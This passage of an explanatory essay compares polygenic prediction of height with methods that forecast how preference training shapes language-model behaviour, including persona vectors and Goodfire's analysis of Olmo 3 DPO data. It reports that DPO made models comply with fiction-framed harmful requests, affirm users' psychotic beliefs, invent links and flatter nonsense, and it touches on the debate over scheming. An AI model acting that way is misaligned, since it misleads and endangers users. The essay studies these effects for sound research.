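where *P(K)* is the probability that random weights give a function of complexity *K*, *m* is the number of training examples, and *ε(K)* is the error rate of the best functions at that complexity. If those functions get 10% of all inputs wrong, each has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 random examples. The first factor comes from the architecture and the initial weights, and the second from the data. Predictions from this formula closely matched the results of 1,000 training runs for several targets and sizes of training set. It is a real prediction from the training setup, although the thing it predicts is only how complex the learned function will be.

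### Whether the bias survives training

The theory assumes that a preference present in random weights is still there after training. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested part of this assumption with image classifiers. They multiplied the initial weights by factors from 0.1 to 2.5, trained ten seeds at each scale, and measured the gap between the best and worst average test accuracy. A large gap means that the trained network still depends on the scale of its initial weights. With batches of 128 images, the gap depended heavily on the training recipe:

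| Recipe | Gap in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Plain SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
| Plain SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| Plain SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| Adam (a widely used optimiser), learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, with a strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 |
| A standard, well-tuned SGD recipe | 0.0 |

At the lowest learning rate, test accuracy fell from 85% to about 59% as the initial weights grew, though every network had learned at least 99.5% of the training images. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 hardly changed the gap. Das and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on the accumulated effect of the updates and not on training time as such. For plain SGD their measure is

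*T = (1/b) Σ η²*

with *b* the batch size, *η* the learning rate, and the sum taken over all steps. By this measure, a learning rate ten times higher makes a network forget a hundred times as fast.

The image experiments in the Occam's razor study also used plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.001, and stopped training as soon as a network had fitted all its training data. The initial scale is likely to matter under these conditions, so its strong effect may not carry over to well-tuned training. The result does not refute the broader theory, because the gap measures only how much the initial scale still matters, and the bias also depends on the architecture. Das and colleagues also averaged over seeds, and networks that no longer depend on their initial scale could still differ because of the seed.

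### From simple functions to dispositions

The networks in these experiments are tiny by current standards. The seven-input network has about 2,000 weights, and even the larger networks only sort inputs into a few categories. A language model produces open-ended text, and nobody can list its possible functions or count how often random weights give each one. Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from inductive biases well beyond simplicity.

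The predictions also depend on how researchers measure complexity. For the small network, Valle Pérez and colleagues tried several measures, including the size of the shortest logical expression for a function and how sensitive the function's output is to changes in its input. The measures were correlated but did not always agree, and they left open which best captures the regularities of real data. For photographs, they used the share of images that lie close to a boundary between categories. None of these measures obviously applies to flattery or honesty. "Praise everything" is a shorter instruction in English than "praise good work and criticise bad work", but that does not make it simpler for a network. The claim that broad misalignment is a simpler solution than narrow misalignment also needs a measure of what is simple for a network.

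The training data can matter more than intuitions about which function is simpler. In the question-formation experiments by Qin and colleagues, the linear rule looks simpler than the hierarchical one, but which rule the models learned depended largely on which sentences they were trained to copy. Someone who knew only that networks prefer simple functions could not have predicted this.

Similar evidence has come up in a dispute about scheming, where a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. One argument for expecting scheming is that many more possible goals would lead a model to scheme than to be honest. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same kind of counting would predict that networks always overfit, since far more functions fail on new data than succeed. The experiments on random weights support this reply because they show that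 functions are far from equally likely. But they do not measure what share of weight settings would produce a schemer, so they cannot tell us how likely scheming is.

The bound is also hard to apply to fine-tuning. It holds for maps with short descriptions, such as the one an untrained network with a standard architecture defines. A fine-tuning run starts from a pretrained model, so any description of the map from weight changes to behaviour has to include billions of learned weights. Like the random grid, such a map could strongly favour some outputs for reasons unrelated to their simplicity. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* suggests that a better starting point is the complexity of a new phenotype given the existing one. For a language model, that would mean measuring how much information a change in disposition requires beyond what the pretrained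 weights already contain.

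## Human height predicted from the genome

Nobody can calculate a person's height from their DNA the way a computer can work out the shape of a short RNA molecule from its sequence, because thousands of genetic variants affect height through processes that biologists only partly understand. Geneticists instead look for statistical patterns in the DNA and heights of very large numbers of people. They have found more common variants associated with height than with any other human trait, partly because height is strongly heritable and easy to measure.

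### Heritability from twins

Long before anyone could read DNA cheaply, researchers estimated heritability by comparing two kinds of twins. Identical twins have the same genes, and fraternal twins are genetically half as similar on average. If genetic effects simply add up, and both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar environments, then

*r_MZ = h² + c²*

*r_DZ = h²/2 + c²*

where *r_MZ* is the correlation between identical (monozygotic) twins, *r_DZ* is the correlation between fraternal (dizygotic) twins, *h²* is the heritability and *c²* is the share of variance due to the environment that twins have in common. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes *c²* and leaves

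*h² = 2(r_MZ − r_DZ)*

*Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (Hill, Goddard and Visscher, 2008) reports correlations between Australian twins, averaged over 86 traits. The averages were 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of 58% and a shared-environment effect of zero. For 42 clinical measurements, including height and blood pressure, the averages were 0.67 and 0.35, which gives a heritability of 64%. Twin studies of height alone give a heritability of about 80%.

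According to *Solving the missing heritability problem* (Young, 2019), the most important assumption is that identical twins do not have more similar environments than fraternal twins. If parents treat identical twins more alike, and this raises their correlation by 0.05, the estimated heritability rises by 0.10 because the formula doubles the error.

### Testing variants one at a time

Geneticists use genome-wide association studies to look for the genes involved in height, which twin studies do not identify. Most such studies look at single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), positions in the DNA where people differ by one letter. Everyone has two copies of each chromosome (apart from the sex chromosomes), so a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant. For each SNP, researchers fit a straight line to height against the number of copies, after adjusting for age, sex and ancestry.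 The slope is the variant's estimated effect.

If researchers tested a million SNPs at the usual 5% significance level, about 50,000 with no connection to height would pass by chance. They therefore divide 5% by a million and accept only results with a *p*-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. Most common variants have effects too small to pass this threshold unless the study includes at least tens of thousands of people.

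A variant that passes may not itself affect height. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants tend to occur together, a pattern called linkage disequilibrium. A SNP with no effect on growth can therefore act as a marker for a nearby variant that does have one. *Towards identification of molecular mechanisms of short stature* notes that researchers have rarely shown that the SNP itself is the cause.

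### Adding up the effects

A polygenic score combines the estimated effects into one prediction:

*score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ*

where *xᵢ* is the number of copies of variant *i* that a person carries and *βᵢ* is the estimated effect of each copy. Here is a made-up example with three variants:

| Variant | Effect per copy (cm) | Copies, person A | Copies, person B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | 2 | 0 |
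| 2 | −0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | +0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **+0.4** | **−0.3** |

If each variant has a frequency of 50%, people carry one copy of each on average, and the average score is 0.2. The forecast for A is therefore 0.2 cm above the population's average height, and the forecast for B is 0.5 cm below it. A real score is calculated the same way from thousands of variants, but the software also has to adjust the effects of neighbouring SNPs to avoid counting the same signal twice.

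The first scores explained little of the variation in height. Three early studies, of more than 50,000 people in total, found 54 regions of the genome that together explained only about 5% of it, according to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*. In 2010 a study of more than 180,000 people raised the number of regions to 180, but these explained only about 10%, according to *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face*. *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group* reports that by 2018, with samples of up to 700,000 people, the figure had reached 24%.

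*A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study so far. It combined data on 5.4 million people from 281 studies and found 12,111 independent SNPs associated with height. In people of European ancestry outside the study, a score from these SNPs explained 40% of the variance in height. A score from about 1.1 million SNPs, most of them individually far from significant, explained 45%.

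The average height of a person's two parents explained about 44% of the variation in height, so a genetic score predicts the height of European adults about as well as their parents' average does. Combining the two explained about 55%, because the score can distinguish between siblings, who share the same parental average.

### Missing heritability

The gap between the 80% from twin studies and the 5 or 10% from early association studies became known as missing heritability. In 2010 Jian Yang and colleagues showed that the measured SNPs accounted for much of this gap. They estimated the combined effect of all the SNPs, without deciding which ones were significant, by testing whether unrelated people with slightly more similar DNA also had slightly more similar heights. Together the SNPs explained about 45% of the variance, according to NHGRI (2019), the US government's genome research institute.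 Most of the variants had been missed earlier because their effects were too weak to pass the significance threshold. The score from 2022 now explains about as much of the variance as Yang's estimate.

Common SNPs still left a large part of the twin estimate unexplained. To look for the rest, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, used the complete genomes of 347,630 British people of European ancestry. They estimated the heritability of 34 traits from about 40 million variants, including many that fewer than one person in a hundred carries. On average, these variants accounted for 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives in the same database, with common variants contributing 68 percentage points and rare ones 20.

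The estimated heritability of height was 71% from whole genomes and 88% from relatives, so about a fifth of the family-based figure is still unexplained. Wainschtein and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including extremely rare variants, large DNA rearrangements that their method detects poorly, and interactions that inflate the estimates from relatives.

Both sides of the old debate say this study settles it, but they disagree about how, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* observes. One reading is that rare variants have filled most of the gap. The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* argues that twin studies were wrong. Three methods that use DNA in different ways all give an average heritability of about 30%, while twin studies of similar traits give 50 to 60%. On this view, relatives resemble each other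 partly because they share environments, so a match with estimates from relatives is weak evidence that a heritability estimate is correct.

The averages may hide differences between traits. For height, the whole-genome estimate is not far below the twin estimate. For smoking, Wainschtein and colleagues' whole-genome estimate is only 17%, but *Within-family heritability estimates for behavioural and disease phenotypes from 500,000 sibling pairs* reports 34%, using a method that is also largely free of confounding by family environment. Twin studies may well overestimate heritability on average, but the whole-genome method may also miss genetic influences on some behaviours.

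For prediction, this mainly raises the maximum possible accuracy. If measurable variants account for 71% of the variance in height, a perfect additive score could have a correlation with height of up to 0.84 (√0.71), compared with 0.67 (√0.45) for the best score in 2022. Larger studies of common SNPs would improve prediction little for Europeans. Much of the possible improvement lies in rare variants, whose effects are hard to estimate because few people carry each one.

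### Scores in other populations

Yengo and colleagues' score explained 40% of the variance in Europeans but only about 10 to 20% in people of other ancestries. About three quarters of the study's participants were of European ancestry. A variant that is common in Europe may be rare elsewhere, where it explains less of the variance even if each copy has the same effect. A variant contributes a variance of 2*p*(1 − *p*)*β*², where *p* is its frequency and *β* is the effect of each copy, so a fall in frequency from 50% to 5% reduces the contribution by about four fifths. Linkage disequilibrium also differs between populations, so a SNP that is a good marker for a neighbouring variant in one population may be a poor one in another.

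Yengo and colleagues consider these the likely main reasons, because the variants' estimated effects were fairly similar across ancestries, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.99. Even so, a smaller study of people with similar ancestry can be more useful for prediction than a much larger study of people with different ancestry. In people of African ancestry, a score using 453 SNPs from a study of about 294,000 people with similar ancestry explained 8.5% of the variance in height, while a score using 9,863 SNPs from 4.1 million Europeans explained only 6 to 7%.

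### Siblings and behavioural traits

Scores also predict less well between siblings than between strangers. The height score explained about 33% of the variance between siblings. Some of a score's success among strangers comes from things that correlate with genes, such as the home parents provide or the region where people of similar ancestry live. Siblings largely share these, and the genetic differences between them come from a random shuffling of their parents' DNA, so family background cannot explain why the sibling with the higher score tends to be taller.

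This matters only a little for height but can matter a great deal for behavioural traits. Okbay, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*, studied years of schooling in about 3 million people and found 3,952 associated SNPs. At a typical SNP, each additional copy of the relevant allele was associated with 1.4 more weeks of schooling. The resulting polygenic score explained only 12 to 16% of the variance in two American samples of European ancestry, even though the study was more than half as large as the one for height. In people of African ancestry, it explained only 1.3 to 2.3%.

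To find out how much of the score's predictive power came from a person's own genes, the researchers compared people whose parents had the same scores. The association between score and schooling fell to 56% of its original strength. The variance a score explains depends on the square of the association, so the direct effect of a person's own genes accounted for only about 31% of the score's predictive power. The same calculation for height gives 83%.

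Okbay and colleagues also found that the education scores of couples correlated at 0.175. The correlation would be 0.031 if people chose partners only for their level of education, so the score must capture other things that bring couples together, possibly social class or where people live. Wainschtein and colleagues found a related problem in their heritability estimates for education and intelligence, which were too high until they corrected for where in Britain people were born, but the correction made almost no difference for height.

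Whether such influences are a flaw depends on the purpose of the score. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* argues that researchers should separate out these influences when explaining how a trait develops, but that they are a legitimate part of the signal for anyone who only wants a forecast. Including them in a forecast is reasonable as long as social conditions stay the same. If a country made university free, for instance, the part of an education score that reflects family wealth might predict much less, even though nobody's genes had changed.

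### Genes that interact

A polygenic score assumes that each variant has the same effect whatever other variants a person carries. Biologists know that this is often false. Genes work in networks, and experiments on plants and animals have found many cases of epistasis, where the effect of one variant depends on another. Hill and colleagues showed why an additive score can nevertheless work well. In one of their models, two genes interact so strongly that the effect of a variant can reverse. With effects in centimetres, it looks like this:

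| | No copies of X | One copy of X | Two copies of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copies of Y | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| One copy of Y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two copies of Y | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Variant X adds 1 cm of height per copy in people without variant Y, has no effect in people with one copy of Y, and subtracts 1 cm per copy in people with two. If Y has a frequency of 10%, then 81% of people have no copies, 18% have one and 1% have two. The average effect of X is 0.81 − 0.01, or 0.8 cm per copy, and an additive score that uses this average will be nearly right for most people. If X also has a frequency of 10%, and Y's effect depends on X in the same way, additive effects account for 88% of the genetic variance. If both variants have a frequency of 50%, the positive and negative effects cancel out, and the additive share is zero.

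Most variants are rare or very common, so situations like the first occur more often. Under a standard model of how variants spread, the additive share in this example averages about 90%. Hill and colleagues also describe a less favourable case, in which a trait changes only if a person has two copies of a recessive variant at each of 100 genes. An additive score would be useless there. But data on humans, livestock and laboratory animals suggest that additive effects typically account for more than half of the genetic variance, and often nearly all of it.

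Critics reply that a large additive share does not make epistasis unimportant. *Why epistasis is important for tackling complex human disease genetics* points out that interacting genes can themselves produce additive variance, as X and Y do. *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance*, a study of monkeyflowers, found that epistasis increased the additive variance of most traits. A variant's effect therefore depends partly on the population. In a population where Y had a frequency of 90%, each copy of X would lower height by 0.8 cm on average, and a score from the first population would give X the wrong sign. The similar effects across ancestries suggest that such reversals are uncommon for height, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat a score's weights as biological constants.

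If interactions explain much of the variation between people, a more flexible model should be able to use them. Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, tested this with neural networks on 28 traits in 125,000 people. Networks that could represent interactions explained a median of about 7% more variance than networks that could not, but performed only 93% as well as ordinary additive scores.

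Even the 7% may not be due to epistasis. In simulations where all genetic effects were additive, the flexible networks still had an advantage of about 4%, apparently because they made better use of linkage disequilibrium. In simulations of a trait produced entirely by interactions among four variants at a time, they gained only about 10%, since an additive model already captured most of what could be predicted. *Modeling gene interactions in polygenic prediction via geometric deep learning* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports better disease prediction from a network that models relations between genes. The question is therefore still open, but so far nonlinear models have not generally improved on additive ones.

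### Prediction without a mechanism

The height score is most useful for predicting averages and rankings. If adult heights within one sex have a standard deviation of 7 cm, a score that explains 40% of the variance reduces the typical error to 7 × √0.6, or about 5.4 cm. The 95% range for one person is therefore still about 21 cm wide, but the average height of 100 unrelated people with the same score would usually be within about 1 cm of the prediction. If scores and heights are normally distributed and two unrelated people of the same sex are compared, the one with the higher score will be taller about 72% of the time.

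The education score also predicts group averages better than individual outcomes. In one of the American samples, 7% of people in the lowest tenth of scores had a college degree, compared with 71% in the highest tenth. But people with the same score differed so much in schooling that Okbay and colleagues conclude the score cannot meaningfully predict an individual's education.

A polygenic score for height uses only the estimated effects of genetic variants, so it can be calculated without knowing how the variants work. It therefore gives little guidance about how tall people would grow under conditions that nobody in the study experienced. The variants do cluster near genes that cause disorders of skeletal growth, which gives biologists useful leads about how they affect height.

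The mechanism of phenylketonuria is known. People with this disorder inherit two faulty copies of the gene for an enzyme that breaks down phenylalanine, a component of most dietary protein. On an ordinary diet, phenylalanine builds up in the blood and damages the developing brain. From this one gene, a doctor can predict severe intellectual disability in an untreated child far more reliably than anyone can predict height from 12,111 variants. Treatment works by restricting phenylalanine in the diet. A purely statistical forecast made before this treatment existed would have been accurate for untreated children but badly wrong for treated ones.

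A developer could in principle build the same kind of score for trained models by measuring a disposition in many models and estimating how much each feature of the training setup raises or lowers it. The score might predict averages and rankings well for similar setups, even if nobody understood why. But geneticists needed data from millions of people to estimate thousands of small effects, and few developers have more than a few dozen comparable training runs. The estimates also might not hold for a new base model or an unfamiliar kind of data.

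## Olmo 3 and the prediction of behaviour from preference data

To check a forecast of what training will do, researchers need the training data and copies of the model from before and after training. Few developers publish all of these, but the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) does so for Olmo 3, its 2025 family of language models. According to Ai2 (2026), the public material includes training recipes, intermediate versions of the models, a set of tests called OLMES, and Dolci, a dataset that contains the individual preferred and rejected responses for direct preference optimization (DPO). Two groups have used this material to forecast how DPO would change a model's behaviour. Their methods build on earlier work on the effects of single training examples and on character traits inside a network.

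### Adding up the effects of training examples

The closest thing in machine learning to a polygenic score is a datamodel. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, predicted how an image classifier would respond to one particular photograph, given only a list of the images in its training set. Their formula is

*prediction = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + θₙzₙ*

where *zᵢ* is 1 if the training set includes image *i* and 0 if it does not, and *θᵢ* is the estimated effect of including that image. The prediction is the margin by which the network will favour the correct category over the best wrong one. For a photograph of a cat, the largest positive effects tend to come from similar pictures of cats, and the largest negative ones from similar pictures of other things.

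To estimate the effects, the researchers trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. Training took about 17 seconds per network on one chip, or about 1,400 hours in total. For new random halves, the correlation between the predictions and the average outcome was above 0.99. Training a neural network is highly nonlinear, yet a simple sum of the estimated effects predicted the results, much as additive scores predict height even though genes interact. However, the datamodel predicts the average over seeds, not the result of a single run.

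Nobody could train a large language model 300,000 times. Later methods therefore estimate the effects from a single run, by calculating how the output would change if one example counted slightly more or less. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate this exactly by working backwards through every step of training. Their prediction is

*f̂(w) = f(1) + Σ (∂f/∂wᵢ)(wᵢ − 1)*

where *wᵢ* is the weight of example *i*, which is 1 in the original run and 0 if the developer removes the example, and *f(1)* is the original output. They tested it by removing random 1% portions of the data that they had used to fine-tune a language model with 2 billion parameters. The predicted losses correlated with the real ones at 0.97, while older methods did no better than guessing. *Bergson* (2026), a software library for data attribution, obtained scores comparable to the published ones in a similar test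 with 400 retrained models.

These correlations apply to runs with a fixed seed. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected error of any prediction into two parts,

*E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)*

where *f̂* is the prediction, *f* is the outcome of one run and *E* is the average over seeds. A better method can reduce the first part. The second is the variance between seeds, which no method can predict from the data. Fixing the seed removes it, so MAGIC can predict what one specific model would have been like without certain examples. A developer who plans to use a new seed would have to average over several runs.

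The method also works poorly on long training runs. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) applied it to complete training runs of a small language model and found that the quantity it carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step, or about 90-fold every thousand steps at 0.45%. When the researchers capped the growth, the correlations between predicted and actual effects were only 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds, too low to distinguish from chance with 12 retrained models per seed.

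Neither datamodels nor MAGIC can forecast behaviour before training. A datamodel needs thousands of earlier runs and has no weight for an example outside its original pool, and MAGIC needs a finished run. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* also points out that a ranking of examples does not explain a dataset's overall effect. For example, Olmo 3 began to affirm a user's psychotic beliefs after DPO. The highest-ranked training pair rewarded compliance, as one would expect, and the lowest-ranked pair rewarded refusal. The ranking did not explain why one kind of example outweighed the other.

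### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which researchers can use to score data for a general trait instead of a single output. At each layer, a network represents a piece of text as a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. A persona vector is a direction in the space of such lists that corresponds to a trait such as flattery. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to find one. Researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then to show its opposite, and a second model discards answers that fail to do so. The vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers:

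*v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻*

Adding a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model is writing strengthens the trait, which is evidence that the direction influences behaviour. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted working vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early in pretraining still worked on the finished assistant. The directions therefore exist well before post-training, and a forecaster could use them in a forecast at that point.

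To forecast the effect of a training example, Chen and colleagues measured how far it would push the model along the vector. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula as

*score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]*

where *x* is a prompt, *y* is the response in the training data, *y′* is the response that the model would give by itself, and *a* stands for the activations. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With only two numbers per list, suppose *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the training response has activations (5, 4) and the model's own response has (3, 3). The score is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1, or 2. If the model already flatters as much as the training response does, the score is near zero, because there is little left to learn.

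Kowal and colleagues also show that this formula is a drastically simplified version of the influence calculation behind methods such as MAGIC. It replaces two large matrices with the simplest possible ones, but scoring 1,000 examples took only 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 for a standard influence method. When the researchers removed the highest-scoring examples from several fine-tuning datasets and trained again, the trait became much weaker.

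### Predicting 265 values before DPO

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels applied this kind of projection to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They define a value as a general consideration that affects how a model answers subjective questions, such as "playfulness & humor" or "mental health sensitivity". *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* is their full account of the work.

They first measured Olmo's values at each stage of training, using an existing test with 43,960 requests. Each request forces an implicit choice between two of 265 values, so each value comes up about 330 times on average. Every request comes with sample answers that range from strongly opposing a value to strongly favouring it. A judge model compares Olmo's answer with these samples to determine which of the two values the answer favours more.

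The researchers turned these contests into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings. Each value *i* has a score *sᵢ*, and the probability that it beats value *j* is

*P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(sⱼ − sᵢ))*

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1.1 gives 75%. The fitted scores are the ones that best match all the results. They changed considerably during SFT and DPO but very little during the final reinforcement learning stage. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO.

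To predict the changes during DPO, the researchers used only the preference data and the model as it was before that stage. They found a direction *vₖ* for each value *k* from the test's sample answers, and averaged the projection over all *n* pairs:

*predicted shift of value k = (1/n) Σ vₖ · [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]*

Here *yᵢ⁺* is the preferred response and *yᵢ⁻* the rejected one. They then ranked the 265 predicted shifts and compared this ranking with that of the actual shifts. The rank correlation (Spearman) was 0.741, so the predicted rank was typically off by about 55 places, compared with about 108 for a random order. A random 1% of a dataset gave nearly the same predictions as the whole, so the predictions do not depend on a few unusual examples.

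The method predicts only the order of the changes in values, not their size. A positive projection doesn't mean that a value will become stronger, because the directions for different values may share a generic component that almost any dataset would score highly on.

### One factor behind most of the shift

Sun and colleagues then found that most of the change during DPO came from Olmo becoming less willing to refuse. For some values, the sample answers that most strongly favour them are refusals. For instance, an answer can show respect for "intellectual property rights" by declining to copy a protected text. If a model refuses less, all such values fall together and the others rise in comparison.

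A forecaster who knew how closely each value was tied to refusal would then need to predict only whether refusals would increase or decrease. A correct prediction could produce a high correlation across all 265 values. The researchers say their method is probably just detecting this change in refusals. They also found that values correlate with refusal in many of the best-known commercial models, positively in Claude models and negatively in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

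They tried to remove the problem by building a second test from requests that models seldom refuse, with no refusals among the sample answers. The shifts still correlated with refusal, though less strongly, which suggests a broader factor related to safety. In some experiments, the projections predicted the shifts better than refusal alone did. The projections also often predicted the direction of the change, which the list of refusal-related values cannot do by itself.

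The group also tested the method on other models and datasets. Most correlations were positive, but the method clearly failed in some cases. One dataset pairs a bad response with a worse one and marks the bad one as preferred. The projection indicated that Olmo would become safer, but it became less safe, because even the preferred responses were much more harmful than what it would have written itself. Unlike the original formula for persona vectors, the formula for preference data leaves out the model's own response.

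Another experiment swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a smaller version of Olmo's DPO data. The swapped data caused larger changes, which refusal explained well, while the original order caused smaller and less predictable ones. If only the average difference between responses mattered, the swap would simply have reversed the effect. Olmo was apparently easier to push towards caution, which its earlier training had already encouraged, than away from it. The effect therefore depends on the starting model as well as the data, and a formula that only averages over the data does not fully capture this.

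Text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text without using the model's own activations, worked better than activations for SFT but worse for DPO. Only activations predicted how training on faulty code would change values unrelated to code. Sun and colleagues call their results overall "somewhat inconclusive", which is fair. The results show that preference data contains a usable signal about a broad change in safety, but it's unclear how much else the method can predict.

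### Goodfire's forecast, concept by concept

In June 2026, Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, published a more detailed forecast in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026). The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as refusals, tables or Christian scripture. The researchers grouped related features, then looked for concepts that were more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones.

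For each pair of responses, a feature scores +1 if it is active only in the preferred response, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the features of a concept gives the pair's score *u*. The researchers also sorted the pairs into groups with similar content and calculated, for each group and concept,

*Δ = (average u inside the group) − (average u outside it)*

Suppose refusals have an average score of −0.5 in a group about dangerous requests and −0.1 elsewhere. Then Δ is −0.4, and the forecast is that DPO will make the model refuse less in such conversations. Subtracting the average outside the group corrects for differences found across the whole dataset. For example, preferred responses may be longer and so contain more of almost everything.

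The justification for the method is another additive formula. If the concepts are independent of each other, the best possible outcome of preference training is

*log π₁(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + (1/β) Σ log cᵢ(x, y) + K(x)*

where *π₀* and *π₁* are the probabilities of response *y* to prompt *x* before and after training, *cᵢ* measures how strongly the response shows concept *i*, *β* controls how close the model stays to its starting point, and *K* depends only on the prompt. Each rewarded concept adds its own term, as each variant does in a polygenic score.

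Dolci has about 260,000 preference pairs. For the main test, Bhalla and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's SFT data and then, using DPO, on its preference data. They compared the model's responses before and after DPO to measure how much each concept had changed. When they grouped the pairs by the content of the responses, the forecast explained 90% of the variance in these changes across concepts (R² = 0.9). A second version of the forecast, for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt, had an R² of 0.58. Many of the prompt groups contain only about 260 pairs each (0.1% of the data), so their effects are harder to detect.

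An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the test was favourable. The prompts came from Dolci itself, and the same autoencoder measured both the forecast and the outcome, so any consistent errors it makes could increase the agreement. The result also concerns how often concepts appear in responses, which is not quite the same as a disposition. Bhalla and colleagues therefore checked several forecasts with separate tests.

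### What DPO had changed

The most serious finding was that DPO weakened refusals. Dolci contains many pairs in which the preferred response complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses, often because the request is framed as fiction. Goodfire's announcement of the study, *Predictive Data Debugging*, gives the example of a user who asks how a character in a thriller converted a pistol to fully automatic fire. The model refused before DPO and tried to help afterwards. On standard tests, models from 7 to 70 billion parameters also complied with more harmful requests after DPO, though the largest Llama model was trained on a different preference dataset. Sun and colleagues used a different method and found the same decline in safety in Olmo.

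Goodfire had already traced a similar problem in Olmo 2, the previous generation, to its preference data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* ranked about 378,000 preference pairs by how closely each one matched the unwanted change in the model's activations. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced harmful responses by 63%, while swapping their preferred and rejected labels instead reduced them by 78%. This is strong evidence that those pairs caused much of the problem. However, the researchers knew which problem they were tracing, whereas the newer study looked for problems without specifying them first.

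Few people would have thought to test for some of these results. When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the model gave many more links after DPO, and almost all of them were invented. General tests of flattery showed little change, but the model began to praise users who sent it pseudo-profound or nonsensical ideas about physics, which it had answered neutrally before DPO. Another group of preference pairs rewarded fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish.

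To check the method, the researchers also rewrote 5% of the training examples to mention goblins, a reference to a real incident with OpenAI's models. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses. The method found this planted habit, and several kinds of intervention largely removed it.

### What could not be repaired

Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways of preventing unwanted changes. They removed examples, added prompts that explained the behaviour away, altered activations during training, and changed the reward itself. In this last method, reward shaping, they replaced the reward *r* with

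*r′ = r − λs*

where *s* is a measure of how strongly a response shows the unwanted concept and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. A negative *λ* rewards the concept instead. The results for the main problems were mixed:

| Change after DPO | Result of the best repair |
|---|---|
| Fewer refusals of harmful requests | Refusals recovered, with much of the gain in general ability kept |
| Invented links on sensitive topics | Significantly fewer, but still more than before DPO |
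| Flattery about physics | Lower on average, but not statistically significant |
| Questionable fan fiction | Lower on average, but not statistically significant |
| Recognising which test a question comes from | Lower on average, but not statistically significant |

One reason for the failures is that the additive formula wrongly assumes concepts are independent. When the researchers penalised one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model also used fewer tables and emojis, much as a change to one gene can affect several traits. Flattery about physics likewise overlaps with flattery in general and with ordinary answers about physics.

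Bhalla and colleagues removed the preference pairs that matched the unwanted fan fiction pattern, but DPO still tended to make the behaviour more common. The SFT data contained a much larger group of similar stories. They suggest that other DPO examples, perhaps ones that reward fan fiction in general, strengthened a habit the model already had. If so, a complete forecast for one stage of training would also require the data from earlier stages.

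Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results because it is building the method into Silico, its platform for model developers. Its announcement gives the R² of 0.9 but omits the 0.58 for the prompt-specific version of the method, which found the physics flattery and the invented links. Goodfire does acknowledge in the announcement that the repairs for these two problems were incomplete. Because Dolci is public, other researchers can look up the relevant pairs and repeat the training.

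### Correlations across traits and across models

Sun and colleagues and Bhalla and colleagues predicted many values or concepts within a single training run, so their figures of 0.741 and 0.9 do not measure the same thing as the accuracy of a polygenic score. A polygenic score for height predicts one trait in many people, and its correlation measures how well it distinguishes between them. The genetic equivalent of the training-run predictions would be to predict which of 265 traits will change most in one person between the ages of 10 and 20. A forecaster could do well at this by knowing how people generally develop, without looking at that person's DNA.

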